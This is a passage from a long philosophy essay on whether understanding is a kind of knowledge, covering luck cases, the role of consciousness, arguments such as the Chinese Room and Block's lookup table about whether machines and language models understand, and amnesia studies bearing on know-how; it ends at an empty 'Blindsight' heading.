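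This is a good reply to anyone who infers that understanding is know-how merely because it involves abilities, but it does not remove the difference between the mechanic and the driver. A person who looks at a traffic light uses an ability to arrive at a belief. The driver also used an ability to arrive at hers when she listened to the mechanic and judged him trustworthy, but she lacks the ability to do much with that belief. Reductionists can call this a lack of further knowledge, though it would have to be a kind of knowledge that she could not acquire by memorizing more sentences.

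### Understanding by luck

Another way to test whether understanding is a kind of knowledge is to look for luck that destroys one but not the other. Pritchard thinks environmental luck, as when a homeowner happens to ask the one honest source, destroys knowledge but leaves understanding intact. He denies, however, that a liar's accidentally true story can give understanding.

Jonathan Kvanvig imagined a reader who learns from an accurate history book why the Comanches dominated the southern plains. Nearly all the other books on the subject are full of errors. Kvanvig argued that she doesn't know these things, because she could so easily have picked up a different book, but that she does understand them. In his view, understanding requires true beliefs and a grasp of how they are related, and it doesn't matter how the beliefs came to be true. He later applied this view to a reader whose dyslexia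 miraculously turns every error in an inaccurate book into a truth.

Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, gives two counterexamples. In one, someone slips a drug into Albert's coffee, and he hallucinates that his dog has bumped a table and knocked a vase to the floor. By coincidence, this is really happening in front of him. Albert has the right explanation and sees how its parts fit together, but it seems wrong to say he understands why the vase fell, since he could just as easily have hallucinated a cat.

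In the other counterexample, a blacksmith likes to play a trick with chestnuts. He usually heats his anvil until a chestnut on it is about to explode, then grazes it with his hammer at the right moment. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, so the hammer itself shatters the chestnut. Becky walks by and concludes that the blow broke it. She is right, but she would have drawn the same conclusion on any other day and been wrong. Grimm thinks she doesn't understand why the chestnut shattered, for the same reason that many would say she doesn't know why.

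Grimm argues that an author whose research is so shoddy that she hits on the right explanation by accident does not understand the events herself, and that her readers can hardly learn to understand them from her. This seems right, and it counts against Kvanvig's view. A reader who finds the one good book among many bad ones is harder to judge. Grimm answers that people often credit such a reader with knowledge as well as understanding, as they do with the child who happened to get the slip marked "Vienna". They become less willing to credit her with either if she has just read twenty books of lies on other subjects and believed them all. If he is right, such a reader has both understanding and knowledge or has neither. But his argument relies on judgments about unusual cases, and not everyone shares them.

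Some philosophers have tried to separate understanding from knowledge without appealing to luck. Wilkenfeld imagines a scientist named Richard who correctly suspects that faulty O-ring seals caused the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. A cover-up then produces so much false evidence that his confidence drops to about 30 percent, though he can still explain in detail how the seals would have caused it. Wilkenfeld thinks Richard understands the explosion without believing the explanation, so understanding, unlike knowledge, would not require belief. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, objects that if someone asked Richard why the shuttle exploded, he would either say he didn't understand it or give the wrong cause.

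Catherine Elgin argues that people can understand something even when their central beliefs about it are false. Copernicus wrongly thought the Earth moved around the sun in a circle, but he understood the motion of the planets better than Ptolemy did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* discusses a reply, suggested by Pritchard, that scientists can use a simplified law, such as the ideal gas law, without believing it is strictly true, so using it need not give them false beliefs. That works for scientists who know they are simplifying, but Copernicus believed the orbits really were circular. A reductionist would do better to say that Copernicus understood the planets to the extent that he was right about them, for example in putting the sun near the center. Understanding a whole subject comes in degrees, and a person can have a good deal of it while making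 many errors.

### Whether understanding has to be conscious

Linda Zagzebski thinks the mechanic's list of abilities leaves out something essential because it doesn't include consciousness. She wrote in 2001 that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands", and called this feature transparency. She reasons that to understand is to see how things are connected, and that one can only see a connection that is open to one's mental view. The contrast with knowledge gives her some support. A chicken-sexer might know a chick's sex without being able to cite any grounds, but it would be odd to say that someone who can't explain anything about the American Civil War understands it.

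Grimm objects that people are often wrong about whether they understand. Suppose you find your refrigerator dark and warm, notice that the plug is out, and think you understand why it stopped working. In fact it had a short circuit, and someone pulled the plug for fear of fire. You cannot tell from your experience that your explanation is wrong. You could say that you at least understand that refrigerators need electricity, but that is also a claim about the world, and you cannot establish that it is true by looking inward.

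Hempel distrusted the feeling of understanding for a similar reason. In 2002, J. D. Trout argued that this feeling often comes from overconfidence and from hindsight bias, the tendency to feel after an event that one could have predicted it. These arguments show that people can feel they understand something when they don't. They don't refute Zagzebski's claim that anyone who understands something is aware of understanding it. A counterexample to that claim would be a person who understands something without realizing it.

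Finnur Dellsén describes a case in which Alice, who has failed every school assignment this year, works out a correct proof of the Pythagorean theorem on her own. The proof seems to her no different from her earlier failures. If Dellsén is right, she understands the theorem even though she has good reason to think she doesn't. Hannon doubts that she would even believe she had proved it. De Regt's claim that understanding doesn't require a feeling of understanding is easier to support, because Wittgenstein's man could recognize the series and continue it without any feeling of insight.

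Grimm also uses evidence from Susan Carey and her colleagues, who showed infants of seven to ten months a beanbag flying out from behind a screen. When the screen was removed, the infants looked longer if nobody was behind it than if someone was, as though they had expected a person to have thrown the bag. Grimm concludes that they understood something about why the bag moved, though they couldn't put it into words. Real understanding doesn't require knowing the mechanism, though critics may say it does. A cook who knows nothing of the chemistry of onions still understands why her eyes water when she chops them.

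Looking times are weak evidence that infants grasp a causal relation, but if infants do grasp it, understanding does not require the ability to explain. Understanding might still require consciousness, since the infants were presumably conscious of what they saw.

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, listening to the news in French. The same sounds reach both men, but their conscious experiences are very different. Strawson attributes this to what he calls understanding-experience, and his best argument is that anyone who has learned a foreign language can notice the difference.

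One could accept that Jacques and Jack have different experiences and still explain the difference through the senses, since Jacques hears separate words and Jack hears a continuous stream of sound. In *On What We Experience When We Hear People Speak*, Nes discusses the view that grasping a meaning at most causes changes in sensations and emotions and adds no further experience. Ambiguous sentences make this view harder to defend. Someone can hear "The chicken is ready to eat" twice, with the same pauses and stresses, and understand it in two different ways. Even then, the difference may be sensory, because she may picture a hungry bird the first time and a roast the second.

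Even if Strawson is right that there is such an experience, it would not be sufficient for understanding, because Jacques could have it while misunderstanding a report. The example also does not show that the experience is necessary. If Jacques could answer every question about the news correctly without it, we would need some further reason to say that he understood less.

In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, David Bourget (2015) distinguishes believing a fact from grasping it. A person who sees no colors may believe that ripe tomatoes are red but, Bourget thinks, she doesn't grasp this. He argues that her lack of conscious color experience explains this better than an inability to draw the right inferences. To test this, suppose she learns everything about light and the eye, knows which other objects are red, and carries an instrument that beeps when she points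 it at one of them. She could then answer almost any question about the color of tomatoes, but she would still seem to be missing something.

In *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget extends the idea beyond color. Everyone knows that life is short, but few people fully grasp it, and those who do may reconsider how they spend their time. This example helps his case less than the tomatoes do, because if grasping a fact changes how people think and act, a defender of the ability account can define grasping by those changes and treat the vivid experience as their cause. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that people may have to experience love before they can represent it adequately, but that their understanding might still consist in the representation.

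*Why Mary left her room* (2023) develops a related account, in which grasping is an act of matching what one thinks about with what one experiences. For example, the driver might hear that her battery terminals are corroded, and grasp this when she opens the hood and sees the white crust. The title refers to Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist, who knows all the physical facts about color but has never seen any.

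The arguments of Hempel, Trout and de Regt do little to weaken these accounts, since seeing the color of a tomato is not a feeling of insight. A bigger problem is that people seem to understand many things they cannot experience. A mathematician can prove theorems about ten-dimensional spheres, though nobody can picture one, and it is hard to believe that she doesn't understand these spheres. Bourget's defenders could reply that her thinking has a conscious character apart from any images, but that reply relies on the kind of experience that Strawson's critics deny.

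The mechanic's understanding of the car is probably an ability, supported by a representation of how its parts depend on one another. The color-blind person lacks something better described as subjective comprehension. People use the word "understanding" for both, and the difference matters most when one is present without the other.

### Understanding without experience

Philosophers sometimes imagine creatures that behave exactly as people do but have no conscious experience, and call them zombies. A zombie mechanic would find the flat battery, explain the problem to the driver, and say correctly whether pushing the car would help. On an ability account, he understands the car as well as a conscious mechanic does. A computer could also understand the car on this account, without being conscious, if it could do the same things in a wide enough range of cases.

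On an account like Bourget's, the zombie grasps nothing, although none of his customers could tell. So no test of behavior could show by itself that a machine grasps anything in this sense, since a machine without experience might give the same answers. We would also need some reason to think the machine was conscious. With other people, we can point to their similar bodies and upbringing, but a computer resembles us much less. Chen and colleagues also note that no method of measuring subjective experience is widely accepted.

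They recommend stating which system is supposed to understand what, and in what sense. If someone claims that a diagnostic program understands starting problems in cars because it can predict the effects of faults it has never encountered, a mechanic can check this by loosening a few cables.

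## Arguments about whether machines know or understand

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, asked whether a machine could do well at what he called the imitation game. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, and proposed this one in its place. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The interrogator can ask about almost any subject. Turing predicted that within about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

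Typing hides the machine's looks and voice, but the interrogator can raise any subject. According to Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, René Descartes had already seen why this would be hard for a machine. He thought a machine might respond to particular stimuli with particular words, but could never arrange words to suit the endless variety of situations people deal with.

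Teachers use oral questions to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learned it parrot fashion, and Turing thought such questions would work equally well on a machine. In his example of an oral examination on a Shakespeare sonnet, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the candidate says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

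The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person, yet we politely assume that other people think. This is a good answer to someone who demands certainty, but a weaker defense of relying on conversation alone, because conversation is not our only evidence that other people think.

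Freire and colleagues note that Turing did not claim that a machine must think if nobody can tell it from a person. His test makes more sense as a source of evidence, so the length and difficulty of the conversation matter a great deal. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that a computer program had passed a five-minute version, but that is little time for an examination like the one on the sonnet.

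### The Chinese Room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could answer every question correctly and still understand nothing. In particular, he disputed some people's claim that Roger Schank's programs, which answered questions about simple stories, understood those stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A reader can tell that he didn't eat it, though the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could draw similar conclusions.

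Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass him stories and questions in Chinese. He identifies the characters purely by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes other characters back. The rules are so good that the people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, but he has no idea that any of the stories is about a hamburger. One can set out his argument as follows:

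1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program when he follows the rules.
3. Searle does not understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Nothing in the argument depends on the details of the program, so Searle concluded that no program could produce understanding just by running.

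According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of what runs the program. The whole system, including the rule book and the slips of paper, might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's answer to the systems reply assumes that he must understand anything that a system inside him understands. Suppose someone asked him in Chinese where he grew up, and the rules led him to describe a childhood in Beijing. Some defenders of the systems reply would say that his body contained two minds, only one of which knew Chinese. Searle thought this begged the question, since the only reason to believe in the second mind was that the program gave good answers. But he has a similar problem, because his ignorance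 of Chinese doesn't show that there is no second mind.

According to the robot reply, a program alone cannot understand, but if the computer were put inside a robot that sees with a camera and moves around, its symbol for "hamburger" would have some connection with actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. He could process these, and send out others that moved the robot's arms, without knowing that he was handling camera input or controlling a robot. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols.

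In the brain simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagined carrying out this program by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with each connection standing for a synapse. He thought it obvious that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. This is probably his weakest answer, because no single neuron understands Chinese either, so we can infer little about the whole network from the fact that no single pipe does.

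Searle believed that brains understand because of their biological "causal powers", which a simulation doesn't reproduce, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. He never said exactly what those powers were. But some simulations do reproduce what they simulate, as when a computer simulating a pocket calculator really adds. Searle and his critics disagree about whether simulating understanding would also produce it.

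Searle later put his argument more abstractly. Programs work on symbols by their form alone, whereas thoughts have meanings, and form by itself is not enough for meaning. Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in 1990 that this last premise was only a hunch. They imagined someone in the nineteenth century who waves a magnet around in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but at a frequency far too low for anyone to see. They suggested that Searle's example of a man slowly shuffling slips of paper might be just as misleading. Searle answered that waves have physical effects of their own, while a program has only those of the machine that runs it.

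Searle stipulates that the room answers perfectly, so his argument can't show that it lacks any ability. Suppose that as he works through the hamburger story, one rule requires him to put a slip of paper in a tray, and another requires him to check the tray when a question about eating arrives. The slip depends on what happened in the story, he can find it in time to use it, and it leads him to the right answer. The slip is therefore a behavior-guiding representation, although he doesn't know what it represents. If we define knowledge by function, we can say that the room knows the man didn't eat his hamburger.

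When Searle compares the Chinese stories with English ones, he finds that he has no subjective comprehension of the Chinese. He draws the stronger conclusion that the symbols have meaning only for the people outside the room, but his own lack of understanding isn't enough to establish this about the whole room.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Searle's rule book could contain any program. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a program that is as simple as possible. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that would fit into a test of a given length. Each time the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block thought this machine would pass the test but would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers would come from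 the programmers.

The table would be impossibly large. If a language has 10,000 words and a conversation is 100 words long, the number of possible strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10³²⁰ strings. The programmers could leave out the gibberish, which makes up most of the strings, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ conversations would remain. They could also store only one reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's choices would multiply the entries. If she contributed half of the 100 words, which take less than a minute to say, the table would still need 10⁵⁰ entries, about the number of atoms in the Earth.

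Block's argument works even though nobody could build the machine. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. A definition has to fit every possible case, and an enormous table is logically possible. If Block is right, a machine's intelligence depends partly on how it produces its answers. A purely behavioral version of the ability account of understanding faces the same objection. Chen and colleagues' table of falling times fails when someone asks about a time that isn't in it, but Block's machine would reply sensibly to any question within the length of the test.

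The size of the table supports Turing's test if we treat the test as evidence about actual machines. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that no machine could store so many conversations, so one that passed a long enough test would have to produce its answers in a way that needs less storage. It might not understand them, but Block's objection would not apply to it.

Engineers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. They usually train them further to give answers that people find helpful. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that a model retains a compressed and imperfect version of its training text and that most of its output recombines patterns from many sources, so it is not a giant lookup table. Lin grants that models can also repeat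 famous passages word for word, so a short test on familiar material might still measure little more than memorization.

### Competence without comprehension

Even an efficient program consists of steps that involve no understanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that all understanding arises from such steps. He described them as having "competence without comprehension", an idea he discussed at length in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017).

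One of Dennett's examples is evolution. An early critic of Darwin complained that, according to Darwin's theory, a process could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett agreed that the theory implies this and considered it Darwin's great discovery. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without any understanding. Termites also build elaborate mounds without any plan of the whole.

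In Dennett's view, Turing made a similar discovery about arithmetic. In the 1930s, a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing showed how to break any such calculation into steps so simple that a machine could carry them out without knowing what a number is. Elevators changed similarly. Human operators followed rules about which floors to serve in which order, and could understand the reasons for them. The automatic controllers that replaced them follow similar rules, but only the engineers needed to know the reasons.

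Dennett held that comprehension consists of many competences and comes in degrees. Some organisms have only the responses they were born with. Others can also learn from the results of what they try, and some can try out an action in their heads first. People can do all this and also use thinking tools that others have invented, such as words, maps and arithmetic. The more of these competences a creature has, the more willing we are to say that it comprehends. But Dennett thought there was no first creature that comprehended, just as there was no first mammal.

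One could accept this history and still doubt that competences add up to comprehension. A calculator might gain functions for logarithms and then integrals without coming any closer to understanding why they work. A gradual process can also produce something of a new kind, as when water warms degree by degree and then boils. Dennett could reply that the calculator lacks further competences, such as explaining a result or noticing that a formula doesn't apply, and that nothing would be missing once it had them all. This is plausible for the mechanic's kind of understanding. It extends to subjective comprehension only if consciousness is also nothing more than a collection of competences, which was one of Dennett's most disputed views.

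Searle and Dennett agreed that a brain can understand even though none of its neurons does. They disagreed about whether understanding depends only on how the parts are organized or also on what they are made of.

Dennett's view of when something has beliefs resembles McCarthy's. We take what he called the intentional stance toward a thing when we predict its behavior by supposing that it has beliefs and goals. For example, we might expect a chess program to move its queen because it "believes" that a bishop is threatening it. In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett argued that to have beliefs just is to be a system whose behavior we can predict reliably and extensively in this way. Freire and colleagues instead describe the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the program is really like. On their reading, we could predict a language model this way reliably and extensively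 even if it believed nothing, which Dennett's own view rules out.

### The octopus

In 2020, when language models wrote fluent text that often became incoherent, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument against them that resembles Searle's. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps into the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers.

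In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus does well at small talk. When the other speaker says she has invented a coconut catapult, it can reply with praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. The paper concludes that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone, because text contains the expressions but not the intentions.

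The bear example poorly predicted what language models would be able to do. Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, partly because people have written so much about both, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people. But Bender and Koller's main argument doesn't require the octopus to fail. Even if it had sent good advice, they could have denied that it knew what its words meant, just as Searle denied that he understood the Chinese he produced in his room.

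Their critics mostly reject the definition of meaning. Freire and colleagues discuss a proposal by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who hold that a concept gets its meaning from its role in thinking. Part of grasping "dog", for instance, is being ready to infer that if something is a dog, it is an animal. A model could learn many such connections from text. Freire and colleagues doubt that the theory applies, because they think it presupposes representations of the world that do not come from language. The objection is serious if the theory does require such representations, but Piantadosi and Hill would presumably deny that it does.

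Jumbly Grindrod agrees that meaning requires a connection with the world, but he explains that connection in terms of function. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he holds that words can have the function of corresponding to how things are, and that language models produce meaningful words by using a correspondence between their internal states and the world. Freire and colleagues answer that even if this is right, the model itself need not mean anything by the words. A road sign that reads "Bridge closed" is meaningful and may be true, but the sign itself isn't trying to communicate.

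### Instrumental knowledge

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul avoid the question of meaning by asking what kind of knowledge a language model has. They credit models with "instrumental knowledge", which a model has if it can respond successfully to a suitably wide range of requests, with answers that are often roughly true and relevant. They contrast this with the "worldly knowledge" of people, who rely on mental models of how things such as objects, places and other people behave.

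For example, a person asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball can imagine both and see that the first is easier. Yildirim and Paul asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 this question ten times, and it was right every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it was wrong eight times out of ten. They suggest that it may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones. Newer models may well do better, but the change of words would hardly have mattered to a person who had imagined the two objects.

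Instrumental knowledge is more than a grasp of grammar. Yildirim and Paul think a model learns to recognize what task a text presents. For instance, the words "In summary" usually introduce a shorter version of what came before. Yildirim and Paul also think a model could translate between two languages by learning which phrases correspond, with little knowledge of the things those phrases describe.

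A model might still acquire some worldly knowledge from text. It has too few adjustable numbers to memorize everything it was trained on, so it has to find regularities that compress the text. Representing how balls and boxes behave might be a compact way to predict what people write about them. Yildirim and Paul admit that this is a "leap of faith" for language in general, though researchers have found something like it in a small model trained on records of a board game. Yildirim and Paul expect most of the worldly knowledge in language models to be partial, but point out that this is good enough for many tasks.

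In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reply that even this grants too much. A map does not know the way home, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. People make these tools and use them for their own purposes, so the knowledge belongs to the people. They regard a language model as another such tool, with no tasks of its own.

Yildirim and Paul accept that a system can have a kind of knowledge because of what it can do, while Goddu and colleagues reserve knowledge for agents that act for their own purposes. The comparison with maps doesn't settle this, because a thing can be both a tool and a knower. A guide dog serves its owner's purposes and knows the way home, though it also has its own needs, which may be what Goddu and colleagues think matters.

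Goddu and colleagues also argue that no amount of prediction can lead to a grasp of what makes things happen. Suppose you see colored lights on a wall, repeating in the order green, yellow, red. You can predict that green will follow red without knowing that the lights come from a traffic signal outside, or what would change them. Children acquire a grasp of causes by acting and seeing what difference their actions make. Psychologists already used the term "instrumental knowledge" for this kind of learning, so Goddu and colleagues also object to Yildirim and Paul's use of it.

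The traffic signal is a good example of how someone can predict events without knowing what causes them. But text, unlike a row of lights, includes people's accounts of what they did and what happened next, including how engineers build traffic signals. A reader who has never touched a traffic signal can learn from such an account what controls it. Goddu and colleagues could answer that she understands the account only because she has made other things happen herself.

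Many language models now run inside systems that let them act. Lin explains that these systems can treat a model's output as a command, carry it out, and return the result to the model. For instance, a model may write a program, get an error message when the program runs, and correct the mistake. The model is then responding to the effects of its actions, at least in a simple way. It is therefore no longer enough to say that language models only predict what comes next, though this ability does not give them purposes of their own.

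### How much to ascribe to a language model

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) go much further than Yildirim and Paul. In *Going Whole Hog*, they argue that ChatGPT has the full range of cognitive states, including understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions, though they leave consciousness aside.

Cappelen and Dever begin by rejecting two arguments that they consider fallacies. One is the inference from "a language model predicts text" to "a language model just predicts text". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but that doesn't mean he is only a basketball player. A van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, and it is also a great painting. A skeptic could add that text prediction fully explains everything a language model does. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody has shown this, and that a skeptic who excludes understanding from the things to be explained has assumed her conclusion.

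Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, likewise reject the argument that a simple training objective rules out cognition. Dennett's example of evolution supports them, since natural selection favors only successful reproduction, yet it produced brains. The example shows only that a simple objective can lead to a mind, and most products of natural selection have no mind.

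The other fallacy, according to Cappelen and Dever, is to treat poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody doubts that they think. Aliens with perfect memories might make the same mistake about us and conclude that we have no minds because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago. This is right, but mistakes can still be evidence against more specific claims. A child who says that 7 times 8 is 54 may not know her multiplication tables.

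Cappelen and Dever's positive argument starts from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions about the capital of France. They then appeal to connections between mental states, claiming that anyone who answers a question understands it and knows something, that anyone who knows something believes it, and that anyone who acts has intentions. They deny that saying ChatGPT understands a question is loose talk or pretense.

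The difficulty is that the word "answers" is ambiguous. If it implies understanding, skeptics will not accept as a plain observation that ChatGPT answers questions. If it means only that suitable words appear on the screen, they can accept the observation but deny that it implies understanding. Freire and colleagues raise a related worry about ELIZA, a very simple chatbot that many users in the 1960s felt understood them. Cappelen and Dever observe that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with ChatGPT. Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance might only strengthen the same illusion.

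Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, takes a position between these two. Hila grants language models a kind of what Sosa calls animal knowledge, because they can generalize from their training data and often produce true answers. But Hila holds that they lack reflective knowledge, because they cannot examine why those answers are well founded. Hila compares this to the difference between accepting the Pythagorean theorem because mathematicians have proved it and accepting it because one has followed a proof. In Hila's view, language models reliably pass on conclusions that people have already justified.

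Cappelen and Dever argue that language models have evidence that justifies their beliefs. Hila, however, holds that the highest kind of knowledge requires access to grounds. Hila admits that people also take most of what they know on trust, as when commuters rely on engineers to have built a safe bridge. But people can check how trustworthy their sources are, which Hila thinks language models cannot do.

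The claim that these systems only pass on what people have already justified is harder to accept. Lin mentions AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with an automatic procedure for scoring its suggestions. On a set of 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best-known solutions in most cases and improved on several. Hila could credit the scoring procedure with identifying the good suggestions. Proofs are a harder case for Hila, because a proof is the ground for believing a theorem, and a system that writes out a new proof has produced that ground. Hila would have to say that the system still does not understand the steps, which would mean that it lacks understanding rather than access.

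Lin distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Functional understanding is roughly the ability to use information appropriately across different tasks, and Lin credits language models with a good deal of it in limited areas. Human-like understanding also involves a body and experience, which Lin says the models lack. Lin therefore advises people to ask which tasks a system can reliably perform, and to use words such as "belief" and "intention" only for carefully specified functional roles. Cappelen and Dever accept applying such words to language models in their ordinary sense, based on what anyone can observe in a conversation.

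Lin's distinction is close to the one between the mechanic's ability and subjective comprehension, but Lin's description of human-like understanding combines several things that can occur separately. Lin also says that language models lack the stable internal state and continuous learning that would support such understanding, since ordinary use does not change what they learned in training. People with severe amnesia cannot form lasting new memories either, yet many can still follow a conversation.

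## Experiments on people who perform well without being able to explain

Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., was the best-known patient with severe amnesia. In 1953, a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing tissue from both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. From then on, Molaison forgot new events soon after they happened. In 1962, the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he could get better at a task with practice. She had him trace the outline of a five-pointed star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. This is hard at first because a movement away from you can look like a movement toward you. Molaison improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having tried the task before.

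Practice usually gives people both a skill and memories of practicing, but H.M. gained only the skill, a pattern called a dissociation. His case shows that improvement does not depend on those memories, but it does not show that the brain has a separate system for each. Remembering might demand more of a single damaged system, just as a person with a weak heart may be able to walk but not run. Researchers can be more confident that two systems exist if they also find patients who remember practicing but do not improve.

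Studies of other patients have confirmed Milner's finding. One common task is to keep a stylus on a metal target as it circles on a turntable at 45 revolutions per minute. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes an early experiment in which nine patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often linked to alcoholism, learned and retained this skill. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues later tested 28 amnesic patients and 66 healthy people on the same kind of task. All 28 patients learned normally, including Boswell, whose impairment in learning facts and events was among the worst then reported.

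Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found a similar dissociation in 1980 with a less physical skill. They asked amnesic patients and matched controls to read groups of three words in mirror writing as fast as they could. The patients sped up at the same rate as the controls and kept the skill for at least three months. Reading time, the measure of skill in this task, usually falls quickly. Healthy older adults in *Intact Acquisition and Short-Term Retention of Non-Motor Procedural Learning in Parkinson's Disease* took about 23 seconds per group in their first block of trials and 14 in their fourth. Cohen and Squire also repeated some groups of words, and the controls gained more from this because they could remember the words, which the patients had trouble doing.

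Maryann Martone and colleagues reported nearly the opposite pattern in 1984. Patients with Huntington's disease, which damages other parts of the brain, were slow to learn mirror reading but recognized the words fairly well. A difference in difficulty between the two tasks can't easily explain both patterns. But amnesia does impair some learning by practice. In some experiments, people press keys as lights come on in a repeating order. According to *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage*, amnesic patients can learn simple orders, but some studies have found that they do worse when they must learn more complex relations among the lights.

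### From amnesia to know-how

Cohen and Squire borrowed Ryle's terms "knowing how" and "knowing that" and suggested that the nervous system itself respects the distinction. Some philosophers have since used these findings against intellectualism, the view that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their argument roughly as follows:

1. The brain's procedural system is separate from its declarative system.
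2. The procedural system holds all know-how about bodily movement.
3. The declarative system holds all knowledge of facts.
4. Therefore, some know-how does not require knowledge of facts.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, reject the second premise. They point out that H.M. received spoken instructions each time he did the task, and that without them he would not have known what to do with the pencil and the mirror. They also cite an experiment in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose use nobody could guess by looking. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only when someone explained the tools again every day. Stanley and Krakauer add that a tennis match would not go well if one player needed constant reminders of what a racket is.

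They divide skill into knowledge of what to do, which keeps growing as a player learns which shot suits which situation, and motor acuity, their term for movements becoming smoother and less variable. They compare acuity to getting better at seeing small differences in the angle of a line, which they do not count as knowledge. Amnesic patients can gain acuity, but healthy people given the same tools would eventually do better, because they could notice that a certain posture helps and remember to use it.

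Stanley and Krakauer also use a test from Aristotle, who thought that a master of a craft can make mistakes on purpose. A tennis player can hit the ball into the net to let a child win, but she has to know what a good shot would be. By contrast, a person looking at a brown table in good light can't decide to see it as another color.

H.M. needed some facts from the instructions to begin, but those facts do not explain his improvement. He heard instructions on the first day too, and he traced badly. Something else must have changed by the third day, and it was not a fact he could recall. Stanley and Krakauer accept this, but they deny that what changed was a skill or a piece of knowledge. Their reply therefore counts against the claim that H.M. had a complete skill without knowing any facts. It explains less about the cyclist, because much of what she has gained since her first ride is presumably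 acuity, which most people would include in her know-how.

Opponents of intellectualism can weaken the second premise to the claim that know-how is never declarative knowledge alone. The conclusion is then that know-how also involves something else, which Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept. Other intellectualists resist even this. Cath suggests that the procedural system may be necessary for know-how without being part of it, just as a driver needs working eyes to know that the light is red, but her eyes are not part of what she knows. Pavese argues that the brain's representations of movement are practical ways of representing a task, of the kind her theory already requires.

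The third premise is also doubtful, because the declarative system is supposed to hold what people can put into words, and Stanley's boxer knows something he can express only by acting it out. The case of a more recent patient, L.S.J., suggests that the brain may not divide facts from skills so neatly. Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* reports that Emma Gregory and colleagues found L.S.J. had lost much of her general knowledge, including who had made famous works of art, but had kept factual knowledge related to her skills in art, music, aviation and driving. She is only one patient, and nobody tested her on the same facts before her illness, but her case is hard to reconcile with one store for all facts and another for all skills.

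### Blindsight

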